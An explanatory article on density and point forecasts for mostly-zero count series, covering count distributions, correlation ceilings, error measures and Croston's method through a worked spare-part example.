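# Density and point forecasts for count series with many zeros

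## Count series that are mostly zero, and two ways to forecast them

In an intermittent count series, many periods have a count of zero and positive counts come sporadically. Weekly demand for a spare part is often intermittent, as are monthly deaths from armed conflict in a single district. Statisticians forecast such series with either a single number for each future period or a probability for every count that might occur. Users often judge the single-number forecasts by how closely they correlate with what happened. This correlation tends to be low for intermittent series, and it is hard to tell whether the forecaster is at fault.

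Take an invented spare part, a pump seal, and its demand over 20 weeks:

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

Suppose that before week 1 a forecaster knew the long-run average to be exactly 0.2 seals a week, which over 20 weeks makes the four that customers bought. If customers order independently of one another, she still could not have predicted that the sales would fall in weeks 3, 12 and 17, because earlier sales would not have helped her predict later ones. She could have given the storekeeper a forecast of 0.2 for every week, although no week's demand can equal 0.2. Or she could have said that each week had an 82% chance of no sale, a 16% chance of one seal and a little under 2% of two or more.

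### How many zeros make a series intermittent

Definitions of an intermittent series are loose. *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the series be non-negative and that zeros separate the positive values. *Why do zeroes happen?* (Svetunkov and Sroginis, 2025) reviews older definitions and finds that they rely mostly on vague words such as "many" and "significant". Some practitioners switch methods at 10%, 15% or 20% zeros, but no theory supports these cut-offs. Svetunkov and Sroginis also object to treating "count" and "intermittent" as synonyms, because electric vehicle charging is intermittent but comes in fractional amounts.

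The best-known cut-offs, from *On the categorization of demand patterns* (Syntetos, Boylan and Croston, 2005), use two quantities. The first is the average interval between positive values, in periods, where sales in two successive weeks are an interval of 1 apart. The second is the squared coefficient of variation of the positive sizes, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. For the pump seal, the intervals are 9 and 5 weeks, which average 7. The sizes 1, 2 and 1 have a mean of 4/3 and a variance of 2/9, so their squared coefficient of variation is 0.125.

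A series with an average interval above 1.32 counts as intermittent, or as lumpy if its squared coefficient of variation is also above 0.49. At shorter intervals, a series is smooth if its order sizes are steady and erratic if they vary. The seal's series is intermittent. If the order in week 12 had been for six seals instead of two, the squared coefficient would have been 0.78 and the series would be lumpy.

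Syntetos and colleagues obtained these thresholds by comparing the theoretical squared errors of competing methods for estimating the rate (the expected count in a period, given what the forecaster knows). The thresholds therefore mark where one method should always beat another, not where zeros start to dominate. If sales occur at random, an average interval of 1.32 means that only about 24% of periods are zero, so a part that sells in three weeks out of four is already near that threshold. Series that are mostly zero have intervals above 2, often far above. In 5,000 monthly series of spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force, which Damato, Zambon and colleagues include in their software package, 90% of the observations are zero and the median series has an average interval of 10.5 months.

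### Distributions for counts

The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate μ, its only parameter. The chance of a count y is exp(−μ)μ^y/y!, so the chance of a zero is exp(−μ), which is the 82% above when μ = 0.2. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean.

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which is called overdispersion. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a second parameter, r. Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, derives it from uncertainty about the Poisson rate. In the model, bookings on a thinly travelled airline route follow a Poisson distribution whose exact rate is unknown, so a gamma distribution describes the possible rates. Averaging the Poisson over those rates gives a negative binomial with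 variance μ + μ²/r and a probability of zero of (r/(r + μ))^r. The extra term μ²/r comes from the uncertainty about the rate, and it shrinks as the route builds up a history. When r is very large, the distribution is practically Poisson.

Overdispersion can also come from the events themselves, as when orders arrive in bunches, and it matters most for high counts. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that Poisson forecasts of weekly earthquake numbers understated the chance of a busy week by a factor of 8.3, and that adding one dispersion parameter removed the shortfall.

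Two further families, zero-inflated and hurdle models, treat the zeros separately. Feng (2021) explains the differences between them in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*. In a zero-inflated model, the count is zero with probability π; otherwise it comes from an ordinary count distribution, which can also produce a zero. If that distribution is Poisson with mean m, the probability of a zero is π + (1 − π)exp(−m), and the overall rate is (1 − π)m. A hurdle model gives a zero with probability p and draws positive counts from a count distribution truncated to exclude zero. It can therefore have fewer zeros than its count distribution would produce alone, which a zero-inflated model cannot. Either family can use a negative binomial instead of the Poisson. The Tweedie distribution, the sum of a Poisson number of gamma-distributed amounts, combines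 a positive probability of exactly zero with a long tail of positive values, though these are continuous rather than whole numbers.

All these distributions can have the same rate and still differ in nearly every other way. The settings below are invented, and each gives an expected demand of 0.2 a week.

| Distribution | Formula for the chance of a zero | Settings | Chance of a zero | Chance of three or more |
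|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | exp(−μ) | μ = 0.2 | 82% | 0.1% |
| Negative binomial | (r/(r + μ))^r | μ = 0.2, r = 0.5 | 85% | 0.8% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | π + (1 − π)exp(−m) | π = 0.5, m = 0.4 | 84% | 0.4% |
| Hurdle Poisson | p | p = 0.9, positive counts average 2 | 90% | 2.7% |

Gudavadze warns against choosing a zero-inflated model just because a series has many zeros, because a low rate alone can produce them. Only an excess over what a well-fitted count model predicts is evidence of inflation. The pump seal series has 85% zeros and a Poisson distribution predicts 82%, so the series doesn't need a zero-inflated model.

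A data set with far fewer zeros can still have a real excess of them. topmodels' *Zero-augmented models*, a guide to statistical software, analyzes doctor visits by 4,406 older Americans, of whom 683 (about 16%) made none. A Poisson regression predicts 46 such people. A negative binomial regression predicts 618, so overdispersion accounts for most of the apparent excess. The hurdle version matches the 683 exactly by construction.

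### Zeros by chance and zeros that had to be

A week without sales may mean that nobody wanted the part or that the shelf was empty. *Why zero sales come in (at least) two kinds*, a post by the retail forecasting software company Blue Yonder, calls the first a demand-zero and the second an availability-zero. An availability-zero carries no information about demand, which could have been 0 or 14 that week. Svetunkov and Sroginis list other sources of artificial zeros, including shops that close for Christmas, discontinued products and recording errors. They point out that anyone who fits a demand model to such data ends up forecasting stockouts.

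For fast-selling goods, it is easy to tell whether a zero means that nobody wanted the product or that it was not on offer. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of a zero is 37% at a rate of 1, about 2% at a rate of 4 and 0.005% at a rate of 10, so a product that normally sells 20 a day and suddenly sells none was almost certainly not on offer. At low rates, zeros are common even when the product is on offer, so a zero is only weak evidence that it was unavailable.

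Svetunkov and Sroginis tested how well an algorithm could detect artificial gaps in demand. They simulated series of 100 periods, planted five gaps of five periods in each, and had the algorithm flag runs of zeros that were too long to be natural. They scored it by the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The algorithm scored 0.981 when demand occurred in 90% of periods, but only 0.473, no better than guessing, when demand occurred in 10%. For a series like the pump seal, then, the forecaster can hardly ever tell from the sales record alone which zeros are artificial, and needs stock records or opening hours.

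Forecasters can still check many series at once. Blue Yonder groups forecasts of similar size and compares the predicted share of zeros with the observed share. If 30% of the days with a forecast of 30 sales have zero sales, the data contain availability-zeros.

Feng makes a related distinction between structural and sampling zeros. A structural zero comes from a part of the population that could only produce zeros, such as people who are not at risk of the behaviour under study. A sampling zero occurs by chance where a positive count was possible. Gudavadze advises against assigning zeros from empty shelves to the structural part of a zero-inflated model where the cause is known. A cancelled flight has zero exposure, meaning no opportunity for a booking, so the modeller should not read its empty record as evidence of low demand. The inflation probability π then covers only zeros whose cause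 the forecaster cannot see.

### A number, a distribution and a correlation

A point forecast is a single number for the future count. It may be the mean, the median or another quantile, and these can differ widely for intermittent series. The pump seal, for example, has a mean of 0.2 and a median of 0. A density forecast gives a probability for every possible count. (The strict term for whole numbers is "probability mass function", but "density" is commonly used.) *Intermittent time series forecasting* (Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the distribution of future values given the series so far.

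The density determines the mean, but series with different densities can have the same mean. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* compares a part that sells one unit every 10 weeks with another that sells ten units every 100 weeks. The correct point forecast of the mean is 0.1 units a week for both, but it would be a mistake to hold the same stock of each.

The simplest density forecast is climatology, a term from meteorology for using the past frequencies of a series as the distribution for every future period. For the 20 weeks above, it gives 85% to zero, 10% to one, 5% to two, and nothing to three or more, because no week has yet had a count that high. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, contrast this climatological forecaster with an ideal one, who always issues the distribution from which the outcome is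 drawn. Climatology is a natural benchmark because it ignores everything particular to the coming week, so a forecaster who claims to know something about that week should be able to beat it.

Damato, Rubattu and colleagues describe past frequencies as a simple but competitive forecast for intermittent series. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict. One of the contest's benchmarks is a version of this forecast that uses only a country's last twelve monthly totals as the forecast distribution. Another benchmark forecasts zero deaths everywhere.

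The correlation coefficient applies to point forecasts. It is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to +1. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists it as a measure of association, the strength of the linear relationship between forecasts and observations. The WMO distinguishes association from accuracy and from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference such as climatology. EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient*, a training page for meteorologists, notes that linear bias leaves the coefficient unchanged. Forecasts that are always double the correct ones therefore correlate equally well with the outcomes. The correlation is undefined for a forecast that never changes, because its standard deviation is zero. The coefficient therefore cannot grade the constant forecast of 0.2 for the pump seal, even though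 0.2 was the true rate.

Now suppose that weekly demand for the seal is Poisson with a rate of 0.1 in half of all weeks and 0.3 in the other half, and that the forecaster always knows which rate applies, perhaps from the customers' maintenance schedules. If nothing beyond the schedules helps predict demand, nobody could give a better figure for expected demand. Yet over a long run, her forecasts will correlate with actual demand at only about 0.22. A manager used to seeing 0.9 on fast-moving goods might well judge her forecasts to be poor.

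Error measures have the same problem. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022) argues that, for retail sales, the value of any error measure depends mostly on the selling rate and the Poisson noise that comes with it, and only secondarily on the quality of the forecast. Similarly, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 may come from a poor forecast of a fairly predictable series or from a forecast that uses all the available information, and the coefficient alone does not show which.

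## Why even a perfect forecast of the mean correlates weakly with outcomes

The counts in an intermittent series scatter by chance around their underlying rate, even when the forecaster knows that rate exactly. In a series that is mostly zero, this scatter is usually large compared with the changes in the rate, so even a perfect forecast of the mean correlates only weakly with the counts. The correlation ceiling is the highest correlation with outcomes that such a forecast can reach with the information available.

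### Deriving the ceiling

Write Y for the count in a period and λ for its rate, the expected count given what the forecaster knows. Both vary from period to period. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of the count into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(λ) + average variance of Y around λ

Counts vary partly because the rate changes, which a perfect forecast of the mean follows, and partly by chance, which no forecast made from the same information can predict.

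A perfect forecast of the mean equals λ in every period, so the ceiling is the correlation between λ and Y. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives it for listeners' ratings of speech quality, which are noisy in a similar way. Among all periods with the same rate, the counts average out to that rate. Chance therefore adds nothing to the covariance, and Cov(λ, Y) = Var(λ). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

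Corr(λ, Y) = Var(λ) / √(Var(λ) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(λ) / Var(Y))

The squared correlation between a perfect forecast of the mean and the observed count is the share of the count's variance that comes from changes in the rate. This holds even when the scatter is wider in some periods than in others, as it is for counts, which scatter more at high rates.

No other forecast made from the same information can do better in the long run. For any such forecast f, the same argument gives Cov(f, Y) = Cov(f, λ), and therefore

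Corr(f, Y) = Corr(f, λ) × √(Var(λ) / Var(Y))

The first factor is at most 1, so the second is the ceiling.

For a Poisson count, the variance around the rate equals the rate itself. Its average is then the mean rate, and

ceiling² = Var(λ) / (Var(λ) + mean rate)

Road-safety researchers have long used this property of Poisson counts. *Disaggregate accident frequency and risk modelling*, a guide to accident statistics, explains that it lets analysts compute the best fit any model could obtain, and that chance accounts for more of the variation when the expected number of accidents is smaller. *Measuring the contribution of randomness, exposure, weather* (1995) applied such measures to monthly county accident counts in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, and found that chance accounted for a major part of the variation in the smaller counts, such as fatal accidents.

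### A part with quiet and busy weeks

Suppose that the pump seal has a rate of 0.05 in 80% of weeks and 0.30 in the other 20%, when a customer's maintenance crew is at work. The forecaster has the crew's schedule and always forecasts the right rate. The calculation then runs:

Mean rate = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

Var(λ) = 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² − 0.10² = 0.01

Var(Y) = 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11

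Ceiling = √(0.01 / 0.11) = 0.30

The share of weeks without a sale is 0.8 × exp(−0.05) + 0.2 × exp(−0.30), or about 91%.

In 1,000 weeks, about 200 will be busy, and in about 148 of those nobody will buy a seal. About 39 of the 800 quiet weeks will have a sale. The standard deviation is 0.10 for the forecasts and 0.33 for the counts, so the forecasts don't account for most of the variation in the counts. Even so, the forecaster can tell weeks with a 5% chance of a sale from weeks with a 26% chance, which may be very useful to the storekeeper.

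Even a perfect forecast of the mean correlates weakly with sales, mainly because the part sells slowly. In every row of the table below, the busy rate is six times the quiet rate and 20% of weeks are busy, so the forecaster has the same information in each.

| Quiet rate | Busy rate | Mean rate | Weeks with no sale | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.10 |
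| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.95 |

The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster knows, so a series has no single ceiling. Without the maintenance schedule or a substitute for it, her rate would be 0.10 every week and her forecasts could not track changes in demand. If she could see the customers' orders in advance, her forecast would equal the count and the ceiling would be 1.

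Models of yearly Atlantic tropical cyclone counts may already be near the limit of forecasting skill. Wesley, Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts*, studied 140 seasons averaging about ten cyclones each. A simple regression on three climate measures explains about half of the yearly variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7. Its mean absolute error on seasons left out of the fitting was 2.46 cyclones. Wesley and colleagues put the lowest expected error for Poisson counts at 2.51, so the regression had already reached that limit, within sampling error. Adding quadratic and interaction terms did not detectably improve the forecasts, nor did a method that searched worldwide maps of sea temperature.

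The regression's errors were also about as large as Poisson chance would make them, which suggests that little variation in the rate remains to be explained. However, this regression uses the sea temperature during the hurricane season. A version that forecasters could issue beforehand, using April temperatures, had an error of 2.81. The difference in error between the two versions is uncertain, but better predictions of summer sea temperature might still improve the forecasts.

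### What lowers or raises the correlation

Customers often buy several units at once. Suppose the two rates above are for orders rather than single seals, and that 80% of orders are for 2 seals and 20% are for 12. The mean order is then 4 seals and the mean squared order is 32. Expected demand is 4λ, which has a variance of 4² × 0.01 = 0.16. If orders arrive as a Poisson process, the variance around expected demand is the order rate times the mean squared order, which averages 0.10 × 32 = 3.2. The ceiling on the correlation falls to √(0.16 / 3.36), or about 0.22, although 91% of weeks still have no sale.

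This drop comes entirely from the variation in order size. If every order were for exactly 4 seals, demand would be four times the number of orders and the ceiling would stay at 0.30.

In grocery shops, buying several units at once usually has a small effect. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, according to *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, shoppers buy 87.5% of items singly, 9.8% in pairs and about 1.5% in threes. If they bought all the rest in fours, the variance around the rate would be about 16% above the Poisson value, which would lower a correlation ceiling of 0.30 to 0.28. The effect is larger in hardware stores, where nobody buys a given bathroom tile on most days, and then someone refitting a bathroom buys a large number.

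Error in the estimated rate lowers the forecast's correlation with demand but does not change the ceiling. As the derivation shows, the correlation achieved is the ceiling multiplied by Corr(f, λ). Suppose the maintenance schedule marks the right number of weeks as busy, but half of the marked weeks turn out to be quiet. Corr(f, λ) is then 0.375, and the correlation with demand drops from 0.30 to 0.11.

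Forecasters can also add error when they compute the mean. Weather centres often average a limited number of simulations, called an ensemble, and some of their chance variation remains in the average. *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components* (Roberts, 2026) sets out the standard correction for this. For the pump seal, it implies that a forecaster who averages ten simulated counts for each week will reach a correlation of only 0.21, even if she simulates from exactly the right distribution. With 100 simulated counts, she will reach 0.29.

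Adding up several weeks can raise the ceiling if their rates move together. Suppose each 12-week period is either quiet or busy throughout. The rate for the total is then 0.6 or 3.6, with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 12² × 0.01 = 1.44, and the ceiling is √(1.44 / 2.64), or about 0.74. If instead each week is quiet or busy independently, and the forecaster knows all 12 states, the mean is still 1.2. But busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out, so the variance of the total rate is only 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and the ceiling stays at 0.30.

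When the sales rate is persistent, a forecaster can report a much higher correlation for quarterly totals than for weekly sales without having learned anything new. She still cannot say in which week of a busy quarter the sales will fall.

### Estimating the ceiling from data

Nobody can observe λ directly, but scientists who can repeat an observation can measure how much the repeats disagree. In *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) played the same sounds to anaesthetised ferrets 10 or 20 times and counted the electrical spikes from single nerve cells. A model can predict only the part of the response that recurs whenever the sound does, so they used that part to calculate the highest correlation a model could reach for each cell. They then divided the model's actual correlation by this ceiling. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response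 to new stimulus types* uses the same ceiling to evaluate a much larger model of brain activity.

Cumlin uses the disagreement among listeners to estimate a ceiling, the highest correlation a forecast could reach with their average ratings of speech recordings. A program that predicts the quality of recordings reached a correlation of 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, its correlation was only 0.392. The ceiling there was 0.701, so noisier ratings explain part of the drop, but the program also fell further below the ceiling.

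Each week of demand happens only once, so a demand forecaster has no repeats. If she assumes Poisson counts, she can estimate Var(λ) by subtracting the mean count from the variance of the counts. The 20 weeks of pump seal sales at the start have a sample variance of 0.274 and a mean of 0.2, so the estimated variance of the rate is 0.074 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.52.

This estimate is nearly worthless because it depends on a single week. If customers had bought one seal in week 12 instead of two, the variance would have been 0.134, below the mean of 0.15, and the estimated variance of the rate would have been negative. Roberts describes the same problem in weather forecasts with weak signals and few cases. Some software moves such impossible results to the nearest possible value. Roberts argues for reporting them unchanged, because they show that there is too little data to measure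 the signal.

A second problem is that the subtraction treats all variance beyond the Poisson amount as movement in the rate. If one customer bought both seals in week 12, the extra variance came from a batch purchase, which lowers the true ceiling instead of raising it. Even with more data, we could not tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

### Faults that correlation does not register

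Because linear bias leaves the correlation unchanged, forecasts of 0.02 for quiet weeks and 0.50 for busy ones would reach 0.30, just as the correct 0.05 and 0.30 do. A formula by Murphy, which the documentation of climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, reproduces, shows what such errors cost:

skill = r² − (r − SD(f)/SD(Y))² − ((mean of f − mean of Y)/SD(Y))²

Here r is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation. Skill is the proportion by which the forecast reduces the mean squared error compared with always forecasting the average. The second term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

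For the correct pump seal forecasts, both penalties are zero and the skill is r², or 0.09. If the forecaster doubles every forecast, r² stays at 0.09 but each penalty rises to 0.09, so the skill falls to −0.09. Her squared error is then 9% larger than if she had forecast 0.10 every week. Murphy and Epstein, in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, therefore treat the squared correlation as a measure of potential rather than actual skill.

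When the rate never changes, the ceiling on correlation is zero. The best forecast is then a constant, and its correlation with outcomes is undefined because it does not vary. A worse forecast, such as the average of the last eight weeks, does have a correlation, which may be positive by chance in a short record. Ranking the two by correlation would mean choosing the worse forecast or leaving out the better one.

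Pooling many series can also make a forecast seem to predict timing when it only distinguishes between series. In a warehouse, 80% of parts might always sell at a rate of 0.05 a week and 20% at 0.30. Forecasts equal to these rates, pooled over all parts and weeks, have a correlation of 0.30 with demand, as in the example with quiet and busy weeks, but they contain no information about when a part will sell. If half of the parts sold at 0.1 a week and half at 10, the pooled correlation would be 0.91, still with no information about timing. Similarly, a pooled correlation for forecasts of armed conflict can reflect knowledge of where conflict occurs and be mistaken for knowledge of when.

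The WMO warns that pooling unlike samples can hide differences in performance and overstate skill. One remedy is the anomaly correlation, for which meteorologists first subtract each place's long-run average from both forecasts and observations. In the warehouse, subtracting each part's average would reduce every weekly forecast to zero. The correlation would then be undefined, which is appropriate because the forecaster knows nothing about timing.

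### How much the correlation varies by chance

The ceiling is a long-run figure, and a record with few events can give a correlation far above or below it. Suppose a year has 10 busy weeks and 42 quiet ones, and customers buy one seal in each of five weeks. The forecaster again knows the rate perfectly, and her correlation for the year depends only on how many of the five sales happen to fall in busy weeks.

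| Sales in busy weeks | Correlation for the year | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 3% |

In about one such year in eight, the correlation would make her forecasts look useless, and in about one in five it would be 0.50 or more, well above the ceiling. Moving a single sale from a quiet week to a busy one changes the correlation by 0.17. Large orders make the correlation even less reliable, because it is sensitive to outliers.

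The standard error of the correlation shrinks slowly as the record gets longer. In this example, it is roughly 1.2/√n for n weeks, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about ten years of weekly data. The textbook formula, which assumes normally distributed data, gives a standard error about a quarter too small. The WMO recommends error bounds for all such results, especially for rare events. One method it lists is bootstrapping, which recomputes the score on many random resamples of the data.

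### The best achievable error depends on the rate

The lowest achievable error also depends on the rate. A common measure is the normalized error, which is the mean absolute error divided by the mean count. Tichy and colleagues, in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, call a normalized error of about 70% excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, and one of 20% disappointing for a product that sells 100. If sales follow a Poisson distribution and the rate is known perfectly, the lowest expected normalized error is about 74% at a rate of 1, 25% at a rate of 10 and 8% at a rate of 100. An error of 20% at a rate of 100 is two and a half times what chance alone would cause.

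To show how easily this misleads people, Tichy and colleagues built artificial forecasts for real sales data from M5, a forecasting competition. They assigned each sales figure a rate that could plausibly have produced it, choosing the rates so that the forecasts were equally good in every department. The absolute error was 0.90 in a food department, where products sold 2.45 units a day on average, and 0.24 in a hobby department, where they sold 0.32. These errors suggest that the food forecasts are worse, while the normalized errors, 37% for food and 77% for hobbies, suggest the opposite. Both conclusions are wrong, because the departments differ only in how fast their products sell.

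One solution is to sort pairs of forecasts and outcomes into buckets by predicted rate, with about five buckets for each tenfold increase in the rate. All forecasts in a bucket then have roughly the same best achievable error, which the analyst can compare with the actual error. Forecasts within a bucket hardly differ, so their correlation with outcomes would mean little. It is more useful to check whether the outcomes average close to the predicted rate and vary no more than expected at that rate.

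A check of the forecasts must group weeks by forecast, not by outcome. In the pump seal example, every week with a sale had a forecast of 0.05 or 0.30, so the forecaster always guessed too low if we look only at those weeks. If we look only at the weeks without sales, she always guessed too high. Among all weeks with a forecast of 0.30, however, average sales are 0.30.

Since real forecasts never reach the Poisson limit everywhere, Tichy and colleagues also set grades for forecasts that fall short of it. At a predicted rate of 10, where the Poisson variance is 10, they grade a variance of 18 as excellent, 37 as OK and 136 as unacceptable. At other rates, the excess variance they allow scales with the rate to the power of 1.5. This is a compromise between a power of 1, which would suit independent errors when sales are added together, and a power of 2, which would suit fully correlated errors.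 Shops have both kinds, because an unexpectedly busy day affects all products while other surprises affect only one.

The grades can reverse a ranking based on normalized error. A machine-learning model for the M5 data had a normalized error of 57% in the food department and 66% in a household department, yet its household forecasts were closer to the best achievable. At Sainsbury's, forecasts by Blue Yonder, where Tichy and colleagues work, had normalized errors from 37% for fresh food to 75% for non-food products, but the product groups differed only slightly when the forecasts were graded by bucket.

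The method is less useful for series that are mostly zero. At very low predicted rates, good and bad models get nearly the same grade, and a bucket with fewer than about 100 pairs can look good or bad by chance. An error below the Poisson limit may also come from empty shelves rather than a good forecast, since running out of stock can cut off the highest sales and make the outcomes look less scattered than demand was.

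### Comparing the correlation with the one the forecasts imply

A full forecast distribution for every period implies how strongly the forecast means should correlate with the outcomes. An analyst can estimate this correlation by drawing one random count from each distribution and correlating the draws with the forecast means. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of correlations to expect if the distributions are right, and the analyst can then check whether the correlation between the forecast means and the real outcomes falls within that range.

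For the pump seal over ten years, the simulated correlations would lie mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. An observed correlation of 0.28 would be no reason to doubt the forecasts, but 0.05 would mean that something was wrong with them. With only one year of data, the range would run from about 0 to 0.6, so few forecasts would fail this check.

Meteorologists make the same comparison with ensembles. *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) compares the correlation between the ensemble mean and the observations with the average correlation between the ensemble mean and single simulations. For a perfect model, the observations are statistically indistinguishable from the simulations, so the two correlations should agree apart from sampling error. Their ratio is called the "ratio of predictable components". Roberts cautions that this ratio is biased unless both correlations use averages of the same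 number of simulations and each average excludes any simulation compared with it.

A ratio well above 1 means that outcomes are more predictable than the forecasts imply. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) treats this as evidence that the forecast probabilities are unreliable. It can happen when a forecaster changes her forecasts too little. If she knew which weeks were busy but raised her Poisson forecasts only from 0.095 to 0.12 for those weeks, the implied correlation would be 0.03, while the real one would still be 0.30. A ratio below 1 suggests that her forecasts change too much or at the wrong times. Doubling the pump seal forecasts, for example, would raise the implied correlation to 0.41.

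Forecasts can pass this test and still be poor, most obviously when the forecaster has missed useful information. For example, a forecaster might use the schedule that misplaces half of the busy weeks. If she knew how unreliable it was, she would forecast about 0.18 for marked weeks and 0.08 for the others, with suitably wide distributions. These forecasts would imply a correlation of 0.11, and she would get 0.11. The test would not show that a better schedule could have given her 0.30.

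Errors can also cancel out. Poisson forecasts of 0.13 for quiet weeks and 0.48 for busy ones are on average twice as high as they should be, but the correlation they imply and the one they achieve are both 0.30. Comparing average forecasts with average sales would expose this error. Errors in the shape of the distributions are harder to catch. In a long record, the implied correlation depends only on the distributions' means and variances, so it can match the achieved correlation even when the distributions badly misjudge the chance of a zero or of a very large order.

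A good forecast can also fail the simulation test. If the analyst draws each count independently but real events cluster, as when fighting spreads from one district to the next, the real correlation will vary more by chance than the simulated ones. It may then fall outside the simulated range even though each district's forecast distribution is correct. To avoid this, the analyst has to simulate the districts together, which requires a forecast of how their counts depend on one another.

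## What a single number can say about a mostly-zero series

The forecaster in the pump seal examples has always reported the mean of her forecast distribution. She could instead have reported the median or a high quantile, such as the 99% quantile, which is 2 at a steady Poisson rate of 0.2 seals a week. All three correctly summarize the same distribution, and the error measure determines which scores best. On a mostly-zero series, some of the most common measures give the best score to someone who forecasts zero every week without looking at the data.

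### How the error measure picks the number

Suppose she forecasts x and customers then buy Y seals. The miss, Y − x, equals (Y − mean) + (mean − x). If we square this and take the average, the cross term disappears because Y − mean averages zero, which leaves

Expected squared error = Var(Y) + (mean − x)²

She has no influence on the variance, and the second term is zero only if she forecasts the mean.

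For absolute error, imagine that she starts from a forecast of 0 and raises it one unit at a time. A step from k to k + 1 makes the miss one unit larger if the count turns out to be k or less, and one unit smaller if it is higher. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

P(Y ≤ k) − P(Y > k) = 2 × P(Y ≤ k) − 1

Raising the forecast from k to k + 1 reduces the expected absolute error as long as P(Y ≤ k) is below one half. The best forecast is therefore the first whole number with at least half of the probability at or below it, which is the median. A fractional forecast can't do better, because the expected error changes linearly between whole numbers.

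The argument also works when forecasting too low and forecasting too high count unequally. If each unit of shortfall counts nine times as much as each unit of excess, the forecaster should keep raising the forecast k until P(Y ≤ k) reaches 90%, so the best forecast is the 90% quantile.

If the probability of a zero is above one half, any forecast above zero has a larger expected absolute error than a forecast of zero. The median of a Poisson count is 0 whenever exp(−μ) is at least one half, which is true for any mean μ up to about 0.69. A part with Poisson weekly sales could therefore average 35 units a year, and forecasting zero every week would still minimise the expected absolute error.

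In the 20 weeks of pump seal sales, the mean absolute error is 0.34 for a constant forecast of 0.2 and 0.20 for a constant forecast of 0. Mean squared error reverses the order, with 0.26 for the forecast of 0.2 and 0.30 for the forecast of 0.

Half of the absolute error of the 0.2 forecast comes from the 17 weeks without a sale. The same is true of any unbiased forecast that stays below 1, because it is too high only in weeks without a sale, and its total overshoot must equal its total undershoot. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark of methods for intermittent demand, found that this share was 53–54% on industrial data for two standard methods that estimate the mean. A forecast of zero has no error in weeks without a sale.

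Knowing when customers are likely to buy doesn't help reduce absolute error either. If the seal has a demand rate of 0.05 in quiet weeks and 0.30 in busy ones, the median is 0 in both. A forecaster who uses the maintenance schedule to report the correct mean each week has an expected absolute error of 0.165, compared with 0.10 for one who always forecasts zero. A manager who chose between them by absolute error would pick the forecast that ignores the schedule.

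Dividing the absolute error by a measure of the series' scale doesn't solve the problem. The last section's normalized error (also called the weighted mean absolute percentage error, or weighted MAPE) divides the absolute error by the mean count. Forecasting zero in every period then scores exactly 100%, and the correct pump seal forecasts score 165%. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the absolute error by the average absolute change from one period to the next in the past data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and considered it the best measure available. But neither divisor depends on the forecast, so on any one series both measures rank forecasts as absolute error does. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, calls all three measures "inherently unsuitable for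 count data".

The ordinary percentage error divides each miss by that period's count, so it is undefined whenever the count is zero. If an analyst leaves those periods out, only weeks with a sale affect the score, and the best forecast for the pump seal is 1 every week, five times the true rate.

### Methods that estimate the rate

Forecasters usually have to estimate the rate from past counts. Exponential smoothing, a common way of following a changing average, moves the estimate a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new count:

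new estimate = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old estimate

On an intermittent series, the estimate jumps after each sale and then shrinks during the weeks without sales. *Count data and intermittent demand* points out that managers typically reorder right after a sale depletes the stock. The estimate is highest then, so they buy too much.

In 1972, J. D. Croston proposed separately smoothing the sizes of the positive counts and the intervals between them. Both estimates change only in periods with a positive count, and the forecast is the smoothed size divided by the smoothed interval.

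Take α = 0.1 and suppose that after the sale in week 3, the estimated size is 1 seal and the estimated interval is 5 weeks, which gives a forecast of 0.2. Nothing changes until week 12, when customers buy two seals, nine weeks after the previous sale:

Size = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1

Interval = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4

Forecast = 1.1 / 5.4 = 0.204

The interval has to be measured from one sale to the next. *Count data and intermittent demand* counts only the eight empty weeks between sales, which makes the forecast too high.

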